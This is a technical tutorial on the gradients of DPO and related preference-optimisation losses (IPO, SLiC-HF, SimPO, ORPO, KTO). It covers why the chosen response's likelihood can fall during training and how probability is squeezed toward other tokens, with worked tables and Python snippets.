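Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues designed IPO to fix a weakness they see in DPO. If every judge prefers A to B, the Bradley-Terry model can produce the required probability of 1 only if the reward difference is infinite. The optimal policy then never generates B, however large β is, so the KL penalty has no effect. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) makes the same point, saying that DPO's implicit reward is unbounded and can overwhelm the KL term, whereas IPO's preference probabilities can't exceed 1.

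We can use the weights to calculate how much this matters when agreement is below 100%. Suppose one pair is judged many times and a fraction p of the judgments favour A, and let h be the gap of A over B. The average DPO push is zero when σ(βh) = p, which gives h = log(p/(1 − p))/β. The average IPO push is zero when h = (2p − 1)/(2τ). With β = τ = 0.1, the gaps are as follows.

| Share of judgments for A | Final gap, DPO | Final gap, IPO |
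|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 8.5 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 22 | 4.0 |
| 99% | 46 | 4.9 |
| 100% | infinite | 5.0 |

As agreement rises from 90% to 99%, DPO's gap grows by 24 nats and IPO's by 0.9. The last row is the common case, because a pair with a single label has 100% recorded agreement, whatever a larger group of judges would have said. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that even with several judges per pair, a true preference of 80% can easily look unanimous. They suggest that RLHF is less affected because its reward model in practice underfits such data and never reaches infinite rewards. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

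The argument is right about where the DPO loss has its minimum, but a training run may stop long before getting near it. If the two gradients stayed fixed, plain gradient descent with small steps would make the margin m grow according to eᵐ + m = 1 + ct, where t is the number of steps and c is a constant. Reaching a margin of 8 would take about 50 times as many steps as reaching 4. Adam partly offsets this slowdown by rescaling gradients that have become small. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trained policies with only three logits, using Adam for 18,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01. Under those conditions, DPO put all the probability on the winning response at every value of τ, while IPO stayed closer to the reference when τ was large. Fine-tuning a language model involves much smaller learning rates, usually a few passes over the data, and parameters that many pairs share. Conflicting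 labels on similar pairs can then limit a gap much as disagreement between judges does. The paper leaves language-model experiments to future work.

Tang and colleagues trained policies on a summarisation task with each loss in their family over a range of β, for 20,000 steps. They measured the win rate against a fixed policy, using an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the judge. As the KL divergence from the starting model grew, the win rate rose and then fell, with similar curves for all the losses. The best β was about 1 for the squared losses and about 10 for most others. This fits the analysis of the weights, since a loss whose weight falls more slowly needs a larger β to keep the policy equally close to the starting model. In a second evaluation with another judge, the choice of β again mattered more than the choice of loss.

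IPO showed no advantage in tests on chat models either. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, trained two Mistral 7B models with nine preference methods and compared their answers with GPT-4 Turbo's on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark. After correction for length, DPO won 15.1% of comparisons with one model and 26.8% with the other, while IPO won 11.8% and 20.3%. The researchers were promoting their own method, which scored highest, but they had no obvious reason to favour DPO over IPO. IPO restrains the policy more at a fixed β, but these experiments give little reason to expect it to produce a better model once β is tuned.

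### SLiC-HF and the hinge

SLiC-HF is slightly older than DPO, and Lambert calls it the first modern method of this kind. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, give the loss as

L = max(0, δ − log π(y_w|x) + log π(y_l|x)) − λ log π(y_ref|x).

The first part, the hinge, contains no reference model. Let g be the policy's log-probability difference, log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x). While g is below δ, the hinge is δ − g, its slope is −1, and the weight is 1. Once g exceeds δ, the hinge and its weight are both zero. The slope is undefined at g = δ, so the value used there depends on the software. Zhao and colleagues set δ to 1. For pair 1 the policy's log-probabilities are −58 and −60, so g = 2 and the weight is 0. For pair 2 they are −62 and −54, so g = −8 and the weight is 1, the same as it would be at g = −80.

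Tang and colleagues' version, max(0, 1 − βh), restores the reference model. Its weight is β until the gap h reaches 1/β, then zero. A pair that the SFT model already orders correctly by a wide margin therefore starts with weight β, whereas it starts with zero weight in the original version.

The second part of the loss is an SFT loss on a target text y_ref, which in the paper is either an example from the SFT data or the best-ranked of several samples from the model. The tables in Meng and colleagues and in Yuan and colleagues instead use the chosen response as y_ref, which would make the chosen coefficient 1 + λ while the hinge is active. In the original loss, the pair's two coefficients are equal, and the extra likelihood gradient usually acts on a third text.

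Zhao and colleagues also tested what the rejected responses add. Further fine-tuning on the preferred summaries alone raised the win rate against human-written references from 45% to 52%, as measured by a ranking model. Training on the same human comparisons with SLiC-HF reached 83%. The 83% figure somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because the summaries kept getting longer during training and the researchers also used the ranking model to choose which checkpoint to report.

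### SimPO and averaging over tokens

SimPO keeps DPO's logistic function but changes its argument. Write n_w and n_l for the numbers of tokens in the two responses. The loss of Meng and colleagues is −log σ(s), with

s = (β/n_w) log π(y_w|x) − (β/n_l) log π(y_l|x) − γ.

SimPO has no reference model and averages each response's log-probability over its tokens. Differentiating its loss, −log σ(s), gives a coefficient of βσ(−s)/n_w on the chosen gradient and βσ(−s)/n_l on the rejected one, where n_w and n_l are the response lengths in tokens. The coefficients are equal only if the responses have the same length. With 50 chosen tokens and 400 rejected ones, the chosen coefficient is eight times the rejected one, which offsets the eightfold difference in the number of token gradients.

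Suppose the chosen response of pair 1 has 50 tokens and the rejected one has 100. Their average log-probabilities are −1.16 and −0.60, so the pair is misordered under SimPO, even though the chosen response has the higher summed log-probability. With β = 2 and γ = 1, s is −2.12 and the error factor is 0.89. The coefficients are 0.036 for the chosen response and 0.018 for the rejected one, compared with 0.033 for both under DPO.

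Because s depends on the policy's own likelihoods, the error factors already differ between pairs at the first step, whereas in DPO they all start at 0.5. Meng and colleagues compare the constant γ to IPO's target, but the two work differently. When the averaged rewards differ by exactly γ, s is zero and the error factor is 0.5, so the pair still contributes to the update. Its weight approaches zero only as s goes to infinity. Meng and colleagues recommend β between 2 and 2.5 and γ between 0.5 and 1.5. They found that increasing γ helps at first but then makes the model's text worse. When they removed the length averaging, the model tended to write longer and worse responses.

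Code for IPO often averages log-probabilities over tokens too, although the IPO paper sums them. Yuan and colleagues note that the TRL library uses averages, a change that IPO's developers later said improves performance. If h̄ is the difference between the two average log-ratios, the coefficients become (1/τ − 2h̄)/n_w and (1/τ − 2h̄)/n_l.

With averaging over tokens, the same τ sets a much larger target. At τ = 0.1 the target is still 5, but in nats per token, which corresponds to a summed gap of 1,000 for two responses of 200 tokens each. A chosen token's log-probability can rise only until its probability reaches 1, perhaps 1 nat above the reference on average, so most of the target would have to come from lowering the log-probability of the rejected response. The weight will stay close to its starting value for the whole run, and the finite target will not restrain training. To match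 the summed loss at τ = 0.1 on responses of this length, the averaged loss needs τ = 20.

### ORPO

ORPO combines SFT and preference training in a single stage with no reference model. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, were responding to a side effect of SFT. When they fine-tuned a 350-million-parameter model on chosen responses only, the log-probability of the rejected responses rose along with that of the chosen ones. Their loss adds a penalty for this:

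L = −log P_w − λ log σ(log(odds_w/odds_l)).

P is the exponential of a response's average token log-probability, so it is a typical per-token probability, and the odds are P/(1 − P). To get the coefficients, write the log-odds as log P − log(1 − P). Its derivative with respect to log P is 1 + P/(1 − P), which equals 1/(1 − P). The logistic part contributes an error factor q = odds_l/(odds_w + odds_l). The coefficients on the two average log-probabilities are

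chosen: 1 + λq/(1 − P_w)
rejected: λq/(1 − P_l).

The 1 in the chosen coefficient comes from the SFT loss. Dividing the chosen coefficient by n_w and the rejected coefficient by n_l converts them to coefficients on the summed log-probabilities.

With P_w = 0.5 and P_l = 0.6, the odds are 1 and 1.5, and q is 0.6. Hong and colleagues used λ between 0.1 and 0.25 for their larger models. At λ = 0.1, the chosen coefficient is 1.12 and the rejected coefficient is 0.15, so ORPO is mostly SFT with a mild push against the rejected response. That push is stronger when the policy assigns the rejected response a very high probability. At P_l = 0.9, for example, the rejected coefficient rises to 0.9. Once a pair is well separated, q approaches zero and only the SFT loss remains, which has no stopping point.

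The paper's formula for the gradient of the penalty is missing a minus sign. The paper also claims that the factor 1/(1 − P) amplifies the gradient when P is low, but the factor grows with P, from 1.1 at P = 0.1 to 10 at P = 0.9.

DPOP and DPO with an added likelihood loss also make the chosen coefficient larger than the rejected one, though both keep the reference model.

### KTO

KTO trains on single responses labeled desirable or undesirable, so it doesn't need pairs. It is named after Kahneman and Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point. In KTO the reference point z is β times an estimate of the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. As *Relative Preference Optimization* (2024) sets out, the loss depends on u, the implicit reward minus z. *MR-Align* (2025) gives the loss on one example as λ − v, where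 the value v is λ_D σ(u) for a desirable response and λ_U σ(−u) for an undesirable one.

Since σ′(u) = σ(u)σ(−u), and with z held constant, the coefficients are

desirable, pushed up: λ_D βσ(u)σ(−u)
undesirable, pushed down: λ_U βσ(u)σ(−u).

Each weight uses the u of its own response. The product σ(u)σ(−u) is 0.25 at u = 0, about 0.10 at u = ±2 and about 0.02 at u = ±4, so the weight shrinks as u moves away from 0 in either direction. A desirable response that the policy has made much less likely gets almost no weight, whereas DPO gives a badly misordered pair nearly the full weight β. This protects the policy from wrong labels, but training also largely ignores the examples that the policy gets most wrong. A developer can use λ_D and λ_U to rebalance a dataset that has many more examples of one kind than the other. NPO, which trains only on unwanted responses, has a weight that shrinks in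 only one direction.

*KTO* (2024) reports results that match or exceed pairwise methods. In the Mistral experiments of Meng and colleagues, KTO scored 13.1% and 24.5% on AlpacaEval 2, each slightly below DPO.

The tables in Meng and colleagues and in Yuan and colleagues both have the wrong sign on KTO's rejected term. Minimising the loss as printed would raise the likelihood of rejected responses. A few lines of code catch such errors by differentiating a loss with respect to the two log-probabilities. The code here does this for pair 1, with z = 0.

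```python
import torch

ref_w, ref_l, beta, tau = -60.0, -55.0, 0.1, 0.1

def coefficients(loss):
    w = torch.tensor(-58.0, requires_grad=True)
    l = torch.tensor(-60.0, requires_grad=True)
    loss(w, l).backward()
    return -w.grad.item(), l.grad.item()   # push up, push down

def ipo(w, l):
    return ((w - ref_w) - (l - ref_l) - 1 / (2 * tau)) ** 2

def kto(w, l, sign=-1):
    return (-torch.sigmoid(beta * (w - ref_w))
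            + sign * torch.sigmoid(-beta * (l - ref_l)))

print(coefficients(ipo))                          # -4.0     -4.0
print(coefficients(kto))                          #  0.0248   0.0235
print(coefficients(lambda w, l: kto(w, l, +1)))   #  0.0248  -0.0235
```

The last line uses the misprinted sign. Its second number is negative, so the step would raise the likelihood of the rejected response. IPO's negative numbers, however, are correct because the gap for pair 1 has passed its target.

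### The weights side by side

In the table, the coefficients are those on the gradients of the summed log-probabilities, and the other symbols are as defined above.

| Loss | Weight or coefficients | Equal for both responses? | Where it vanishes | Can it turn negative? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | βσ(−βh) | Yes | Only as h → ∞ | No |
| IPO, summed | 1/τ − 2h | Yes | At h = 1/(2τ) | Yes, beyond that gap |
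| IPO, averaged | (1/τ − 2h̄)/n_w and (1/τ − 2h̄)/n_l | Only at equal lengths | At h̄ = 1/(2τ) | Yes, beyond that gap |
| SLiC-HF, hinge part | 1 if g < δ, otherwise 0 | Yes | From g = δ onwards | No |
| SimPO | βσ(−s)/n_w and βσ(−s)/n_l | Only at equal lengths | Only as s → ∞ | No |
| ORPO | [1 + λq/(1 − P_w)]/n_w and [λq/(1 − P_l)]/n_l | Not in general | Chosen: never. Rejected: as P_l → 0 | No |
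| KTO | λ_D βσ(u)σ(−u) or λ_U βσ(u)σ(−u) | Not in general | As u → ∞ and as u → −∞ | No |

Label-smoothed DPO, which allows for a share of wrong labels, would join IPO as a loss whose weight can turn negative.

IPO starts with a weight of 10 and DPO with 0.05, but under Adam IPO's steps are not 200 times as long. Adam does preserve the balance between the chosen and rejected gradients in losses that give them unequal coefficients.

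## Checking whether the chosen response becomes more likely

The DPO gradient has one term that raises the chosen response's log-probability and one that lowers the rejected response's, yet in many training runs both log-probabilities fall. *InfoPO* (Xiao, Ge and colleagues, 2025) plots a typical case, a DPO run on Mistral 7B in which the average likelihood of the chosen responses declines while the margin grows. This can happen because both terms update the same parameters, so each term changes the probabilities of both responses. The pair weight can't explain the decline, because it multiplies both terms equally.

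### The change after one step

Write g_w and g_l for the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities. One DPO step on a single pair changes the parameters by

Δθ = C(g_w − g_l),

where C is the learning rate times the pair weight. If the step is small, a log-probability changes by roughly the inner product of its own gradient with Δθ. The inner product ⟨a, b⟩ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and sums the results, so it is positive when they point in broadly the same direction. The inner product of a vector with itself is its squared norm, ‖a‖². With this first-order approximation, Yuan and colleagues obtain

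Δlog π(y_w|x) ≈ C(‖g_w‖² − ⟨g_w, g_l⟩)
Δlog π(y_l|x) ≈ C(⟨g_w, g_l⟩ − ‖g_l‖²).

The change in each response's probability also depends on the other response's gradient, a dependence that Yuan and colleagues call gradient entanglement. When the inner product of the two gradients is positive, pushing the rejected response's probability down also lowers the chosen one's, and pushing the chosen response's probability up also raises the rejected one's.

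Subtracting the second line from the first gives the change in the log-ratio gap, C‖g_w − g_l‖², which is never negative. A small step on one pair therefore widens its gap in all three cases.

| Inner product ⟨g_w, g_l⟩ | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Below both squared norms | Rises | Falls |
| Above ‖g_w‖² but below ‖g_l‖² | Falls | Falls further |
| Above ‖g_l‖² but below ‖g_w‖² | Rises further | Rises |

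Suppose the squared norms are 4 for the chosen gradient and 9 for the rejected one, and C = 0.01.

| Inner product | Change in chosen | Change in rejected | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +0.01 | −0.06 | +0.07 |
| 5 | −0.01 | −0.04 | +0.03 |

With an inner product of 5, both responses become less likely, and the loss still goes down because the gap has grown.

In both rows the two changes add up to −0.05. Adding the two formulas cancels the inner product and leaves C(‖g_w‖² − ‖g_l‖²), so the average of the two log-probabilities falls whenever the rejected gradient has the larger norm. The inner product only affects how fast the two log-probabilities separate. When it is 3, they separate fast enough for the chosen response to become more likely even though the average falls, but when it is 5, the chosen response becomes less likely. If the two norms were equal, the chosen response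 could not become less likely to first order, however similar the gradients were.

Yuan and colleagues report that the rejected gradient often has a larger norm than the chosen gradient. Longer responses and less likely tokens produce larger gradients, as we saw in the token-by-token form of the DPO step. A response that is already likely under the policy, perhaps because it was in the SFT data, therefore tends to have a small gradient.

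Xiao and colleagues and *3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2024) make the stronger claim that the rejected gradient grows without limit as the rejected response's probability approaches zero. Yan and colleagues get this result by differentiating the loss with respect to the probability instead of its logarithm. That derivative does grow without limit, but the same change in the logits moves a tiny probability by a correspondingly tiny amount, and the two effects cancel. Per token, the norm of the gradient with respect to the logits never exceeds √2, and the pair weight shrinks as the gap grows, so the imbalance can be large but doesn't grow without limit.

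For every loss f(h), the pair weight appears in these formulas only as part of C, so it changes how far the two log-probabilities move but not which case a pair falls into. Given the same gradients, DPO, the hinge and summed IPO all move the two responses in the same directions, except when an IPO pair is beyond its target. C is then negative, and both log-probabilities move in the opposite direction. With an inner product of 5, both responses would then become more likely.

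For losses with unequal coefficients d_w and d_l, the chosen response becomes more likely if the inner product is below (d_w/d_l)‖g_w‖², and the rejected response becomes less likely if the inner product is below (d_l/d_w)‖g_l‖². In the example with an inner product of 5, both conditions hold when d_w/d_l is between 1.25 and 1.8. Both responses would become less likely at DPO's ratio of 1, and more likely at a ratio of 2. Chen, Wu and colleagues call this range the disentanglement band in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (2026). In their runs on Pythia 2.8B, DPO and IPO frequently made both responses less likely, while CPO, a reference-free variant of DPO with an added SFT loss on the chosen response, sometimes made both more likely.

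### Which pairs have a large inner product

Chen and colleagues measured the angle between the two gradients during training and found them positively correlated in most cases. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) plausibly attributes this to the two responses sharing a prompt and internal representations of the vocabulary.

In the simplest case that Yuan and colleagues work out, each response is a single token, only the model's last layer is trainable, and the model spreads its probability evenly over M tokens. If h is the last layer's input vector, the gradients of the two tokens' log-probabilities have an inner product of −‖h‖²/M, and each has a squared norm of (M − 1)‖h‖²/M. Because the inner product is negative, the chosen token becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely.

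The result changes when the responses differ at one token in the middle and then continue with the same words. To analyse this, Yuan and colleagues treat the logits at each position as the trainable parameters and let the two responses share them. The tokens before the difference don't change, because their gradients cancel. At the difference, the chosen token's log-probability rises by C times

1 − (probability of the chosen token) + (probability of the rejected token).

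After the point where the two responses differ, the tokens they share become less likely in the chosen response, provided that these tokens were more likely following the chosen text than following the rejected text. This assumption comes from *Smaug* (Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues, 2024), which proposed DPOP. The paper's main text swaps the two probabilities by mistake, but its appendix has them right.

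The shared tokens can outweigh the one that differs. Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, and the model gives the shared token a probability of 0.9 after the chosen text and 0.7 after the rejected text. That token's log-probability in the chosen response then falls by 0.04C. If the two differing tokens are initially equally likely, the log-probability of the chosen one rises by C, so 25 such shared tokens would cancel the gain. If the shared token's probabilities are 0.6 and 0.3 instead, its log-probability falls by 0.24C, and five such tokens would more than cancel the gain.

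Yuan and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small with a sentiment task. In one dataset the responses were just "Positive" and "Negative". In others, both responses continued with the same words after the label, such as "sentiment based on my judgement". The chosen log-probability rose only in the single-token dataset, and it fell further with the long suffix than with the short one. The gradients of the two label words had a negative inner product, while the gradients of some of the shared words were almost parallel across the two responses.

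These results fit an earlier finding by Pal and colleagues. According to Yuan and colleagues, that work found that the log-probability of the chosen response fell during DPO on datasets where the two responses were a small edit distance apart, meaning that a few insertions, deletions or substitutions turn one into the other. An example would be a corrected solution to a mathematics problem paired with the faulty original.

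But edit distance is a poor guide on more varied data. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback, a dataset of general chat responses, by edit distance and trained models on subsets of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. The chosen log-probability rose in almost every subset, and the few declines were small and unrelated to the ranking. A similarity score based on the model's hidden representations did predict which subsets would lower the chosen log-probability. Edit distance may have failed here because few UltraFeedback pairs are close enough in wording for the shared-suffix argument to apply.

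Razin and colleagues also found that the chosen response can become less likely even when the two responses share no tokens. They trained three models with DPO on a single prompt with one-token responses, such as "Yes" over "No". The chosen token's probability dropped by at least 0.21 in every run, and for Llama-3-8B it fell on average from 0.99 to 0.03 at its lowest point. Yuan and colleagues proved a single-token result that seems to contradict this, but they assumed that everything below the last layer is frozen and that probabilities are evenly spread. Razin and colleagues trained the lower layers too and usually started from a model that strongly favoured the chosen token.

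To test longer responses, Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit post summaries. They used β = 0.1 and one pass over the data, and tracked the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses in held-out pairs. With DPO, both tended to fall, the rejected one faster. Losses that add a likelihood term for the chosen response raised its log-probability, as the conditions on d_w and d_l suggest. The two log-probabilities also rose and fell together from step to step under every loss they tried.

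### Where the one-pair calculation can go wrong

In the GPT-2 experiment, the measured inner products in the two suffix datasets stayed below the threshold, so the calculation predicted that the chosen response would become more likely, but it became less likely. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the first-order approximation was too loose. The formula explains why the chosen response can become either more or less likely, but it doesn't reliably predict which will happen in a given run.

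Other pairs in the batch are another likely source of error. If w_j is the weight of pair j, the chosen log-probability of pair i changes by roughly the learning rate times the average over the batch of

w_j⟨g_w of pair i, g_w of pair j − g_l of pair j⟩.

In a batch of 64, all but one of these terms come from other pairs. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), one step on an isolated pair made the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, with almost no effect on unrelated text. When training used many pairs, their gradients affected related responses elsewhere in the data, which could make a chosen response less likely.

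Adam rescales the gradient for each parameter, so the norms and the inner product need the same per-parameter factors as weights. Training on a pair that makes the chosen response more likely under plain gradient descent may make it less likely under Adam. Adam's update also depends on gradients from earlier batches, because it uses a running average.

The probability of the chosen response can also change direction during training. Yan and colleagues trained a small network with 4 prompts and 10 possible responses for 500 epochs of DPO. The chosen responses became more likely at first and then less likely, as probability moved to responses outside the dataset. A check after the first hundred steps would not have shown the decline.

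### What the loss leaves undetermined

DPO doesn't correct an equal fall in both responses' log-probabilities, because its loss depends only on h, which such a fall leaves unchanged. Policies A and B in the first worked example differ in this way and have the same loss. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call this likelihood underdetermination. They note that after SFT, both responses in a pair are far more likely than meaningless text, so forgetting during further training tends to make both less likely. Once h is large, the weight is close to zero, and training on the pair does almost nothing to make either response more likely again.

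The chosen response's log-probability can fall along with the rejected one's because both depend on the same model parameters. If the two log-probabilities were independent parameters, each step would raise the chosen one and lower the rejected one by the same amount, so their average wouldn't change. The loss depends only on the difference between them, which allows a shared fall to continue but doesn't cause it.

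Guo and colleagues trace the problem to limited data, the same lack of coverage that left IPO's optimum undetermined in the example with three responses. The possible responses can't all become less likely at once, but the few in a dataset can, if responses outside it become more likely.

### Fine-tuning on the chosen responses first

There is a separate reason to expect the chosen likelihood to fall, which doesn't depend on the rejected gradient. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, start from the average log-ratio over responses sampled from the reference model. By the definition of the KL divergence,

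average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) = −KL(π_ref ‖ π).

The divergence here runs in the opposite direction from the one in the RLHF penalty. The average log-ratio under the reference is zero at the start and becomes negative as soon as the policy differs from the reference. In the earlier two-response example, the reference gave the responses probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the optimal policy gave them about 0.36 and 0.64. The first log-ratio is negative and the second is positive, and their average under the reference is about −0.12.

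This doesn't show that the chosen responses become less likely, because the average covers everything the reference would write. But developers often create the reference by fine-tuning on the chosen responses, which is the original DPO recipe when no SFT model is available. The reference then produces text that resembles those responses, so their average log-ratio should also be negative. SFT has already raised the likelihood of the chosen responses about as far as it can, so training towards any other goal will tend to lower it.

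Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on TL;DR with and without SFT before DPO. With SFT, the implicit rewards of both the chosen and rejected responses fell while the margin between them grew. Without SFT, the average implicit reward showed little trend, and the average for chosen responses stayed above zero.

The argument holds only if the chosen responses resemble samples from the reference model. A short SFT run on a finite dataset makes this only roughly true, and the match may be poor if the chosen responses came from a stronger model. When both responses were sampled from the reference model, as in the original RLHF recipe, the identity applies to the average of their log-ratios, so the chosen response's log-ratio can rise as long as the rejected response's falls by more.

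The identity also predicts the size of the fall. A developer can estimate it by sampling fresh responses from the reference and computing their average log-ratio under the trained policy. If this average is −3 while the average over the chosen responses is −30, the argument explains little of the decline. Early in training the predicted fall is tiny, because the KL divergence grows with the square of the policy's movement, so half the movement gives a quarter of the fall. Gradient entanglement, however, can lower the chosen response's probability in direct proportion to the step.

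The chosen log-probability can fall even without SFT on the chosen responses. Yuan and colleagues did no SFT before their TL;DR runs, and it still tended to fall under DPO. Razin and colleagues also saw declines in base models without SFT. The decline isn't inevitable, though, since the chosen responses in many of their UltraFeedback subsets became more likely.

### What to log

The loss, the margin and the share of correctly ordered pairs can all improve while the chosen response becomes less likely, so a training log should include the summed log-probabilities of both responses. Ideally these are measured on a fixed set of held-out pairs, because averages over training batches also vary with the pairs in each batch. Log-ratios to the reference model are easier to compare across pairs. If the training code reports only implicit rewards, dividing them by β gives the log-ratios. At β = 0.1,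 an implicit reward of −2 means the response's log-probability is 20 nats lower than under the reference model.

*DPO-Shift* (2025) compares the distribution of log-probabilities on a test set before and after DPO. The average fell for both chosen and rejected responses, although some ranges of likelihood contained more responses than before. Because an average doesn't show how many pairs moved in each direction, the function below also reports those counts. Its inputs are tensors with one entry per held-out pair, and n_w is the number of tokens in the chosen response.

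```python
def pair_report(pol_w, pol_l, ref_w, ref_l, n_w):
    r_w, r_l = pol_w - ref_w, pol_l - ref_l      # log-ratios
    share = lambda mask: mask.float().mean().item()
    return {
        "chosen": r_w.mean().item(),
        "rejected": r_l.mean().item(),
        "gap": (r_w - r_l).mean().item(),
        "chosen, per token": (r_w / n_w).mean().item(),
        "chosen up, rejected down": share((r_w > 0) & (r_l < 0)),
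        "both down": share((r_w < 0) & (r_l < 0)),
        "both up": share((r_w > 0) & (r_l > 0)),
    }
```

The log-ratios compare the policy with the start of training. To see what is happening now, compare two successive checkpoints.

| Chosen | Rejected | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Falls | Both responses are moving in the intended directions. |
| Falls | Falls further | The rejected gradients are probably larger and overlap with the chosen ones, or SFT had already raised the chosen responses close to their maximum. Read samples from the policy before changing the loss. |
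| Rises further | Rises | The chosen gradients are probably larger. This is a problem if the purpose was to make the rejected outputs rare. |
| Falls | Rises | The gap is shrinking, which a small step on these pairs alone can't cause. Check for swapped labels, a sign error, conflicting pairs, too high a learning rate or overfitting. With IPO, also check for pairs beyond their target. |
| Hardly moves | Hardly moves | The learning rate may be too low, or the pair weights may be close to zero. |

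When both responses become less likely, measuring the gradients can help find the cause. Computing g_w and g_l for every parameter takes a lot of compute, but Chen and colleagues found on Mistral 7B that gradients from the output layer alone gave a similar disentanglement band. If the inner product of g_w and g_l exceeds ‖g_w‖² on most pairs, entanglement within each pair is enough to explain the fall. If it doesn't, other pairs or the optimiser are more likely causes.

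### When a falling chosen likelihood is harmless

A drop in the chosen response's log-probability is hard to interpret without knowing the response's length. A drop of 5 nats over 200 tokens multiplies each token's probability by about 0.975 on average, which may only reflect a slight change of wording. The same drop on a one-token answer makes that answer about 150 times less likely.

Whether a larger fall matters depends on which responses gain probability. Razin and colleagues call a fall benign if those responses are as good as the chosen one. They suggest this may be common in general instruction following, since DPO has produced many good chat models. In their safety experiments, however, DPO on pairs meant to teach refusal cut Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on unsafe prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%.

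Whether the chosen response should become more likely also depends on where it came from. If it is merely the better of two samples from a mediocre model, there is no particular reason to raise its likelihood, and the policy may improve by moving away from both samples. Yuan and colleagues note that it is unclear what should happen to the two likelihoods in this case. They want the policy to keep or raise the likelihood of chosen responses that are expert demonstrations, correct solutions or the outputs of a much stronger model. With such data, a sustained fall is a reason to stop and look at samples.

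## Working out where the probability taken from rejected responses goes

When the chosen and rejected responses both become less likely, all the probability they lose goes to other responses, which don't appear in the loss. To see which responses gain, we can start with a single token, where we can calculate the whole distribution.

### Pushing down one token

With z for the logits, the softmax gives token y the log-probability

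log p_y = z_y − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Differentiate this with respect to the logit of some token k. The first part contributes 1 if k is y and 0 otherwise. The second contributes exp(z_k)/Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which is p_k. Hence

∂ log p_y / ∂z_k = 1[k = y] − p_k.

The gradient of log p_y with respect to the logits is 1 − p_y for token y and −p_k for every other token k. The likelihood term adds a multiple of this gradient to the logits, and the unlikelihood term subtracts one. Subtracting it lowers y's logit in proportion to 1 − p_y and raises each other token's logit in proportion to that token's probability, so the most likely of the other tokens gets the largest increase.

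Suppose a model continues "The soup was" with one of four words. The table shows one step of size 1 on the logits.

| | hot | good | cold | blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| After pushing down "blue" | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.056 | 0.002 |
| After pushing down "hot" | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.012 |

When the step pushes down "hot", every alternative gains probability, but when it pushes down "blue", only "hot" does. The probabilities of "good" and "cold" then fall by about 0.095 in total, twelve times as much as that of "blue". The logits of "good" and "cold" rise by 0.20 and 0.09, but the logit of "hot" rises by 0.70, and the softmax depends only on differences between logits.

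A short calculation gives the general rule for small steps. The log-probability of a token changes by the change in its own logit minus the probability-weighted average of all the logit changes. If the step pushes down token r, another token i gains only if

p_i > S − p_r,

where S is the sum of the squared probabilities. S is large when the distribution is concentrated on a few tokens, and here it is 0.538. Pushing down "blue" sets the threshold at 0.528, which only "hot" exceeds. Pushing down "hot" makes the threshold negative, so everything else gains. If all the tokens are equally likely, the threshold is zero and the alternatives gain equally.

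Ren and Sutherland named this the squeezing effect. For a softmax layer on fixed features, they prove that a step of any size lowers the probability of the token it pushes down and raises that of the most likely other token. They also describe trends. Likely tokens tend to gain probability and unlikely ones to lose it, and the effect is stronger when the distribution is more peaked or the rejected token is less likely. The last two trends follow from the threshold, which rises when S is larger or p_r is smaller.

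DPO's pair weight gives little protection against this. The weight depends on the log-ratio gap, and a rejected response that is extremely unlikely under both the policy and the reference has a log-ratio of zero, so its pair starts with the usual error factor of 0.5. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* calls such responses "easy negatives" and argues that the weight falls too slowly even after the policy has separated the pair. The argument is about pairs with σ(m) between 0.8 and 0.99. At β = 0.1, the gap in these pairs has already grown by 14 to 46 nats, but their error factors are still between 0.2 and 0.01.

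### Adding the push on the chosen token

So far only the rejected token has moved anything. In DPO the chosen token gets a push of equal strength in the other direction. If both tokens follow the same text, they share one softmax, and the step changes the logits by a multiple of

(e_w − p) − (e_l − p) = e_w − e_l,

where e_w is a vector with a 1 for the chosen token and zeros elsewhere, and e_l is the same for the rejected token. The two p terms cancel. The chosen logit goes up, the rejected logit goes down by the same amount, and no other logit moves. The chosen token must then become more likely, whatever the size of the step, and the tokens outside the pair keep their proportions to one another. With "cold" chosen and "blue" rejected, "cold" rises from 0.09 to 0.21 and "hot" falls from 0.70 to 0.61, the opposite of squeezing.

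```python
import numpy as np

p = np.array([0.70, 0.20, 0.09, 0.01])    # hot, good, cold, blue
e = np.eye(4)

def step(up, down, a=1.0, b=1.0):
    change = -b * (e[down] - p)
    if up is not None:
        change = change + a * (e[up] - p)
    q = p * np.exp(change)
    return (q / q.sum()).round(3)

print(step(None, 3))                # [0.803 0.139 0.056 0.002]
print(step(None, 0))                # [0.595 0.28  0.113 0.012]
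print(step(2, 3))                   # [0.61  0.174 0.213 0.003]
print(step(2, 3, a=0.5, b=2.5))     # [0.856 0.09  0.054 0.   ]
```

The last line shows what happens when the pushes are unequal. If the chosen token gets a push of strength a and the rejected token one of strength b, the logits change by

a·e_w − b·e_l + (b − a)p.

The remaining term, (b − a)p, causes the squeeze. With a = 0.5 and b = 2.5, it lowers the probability of "cold" from 0.09 to 0.054, even though the likelihood term pushes that probability up.

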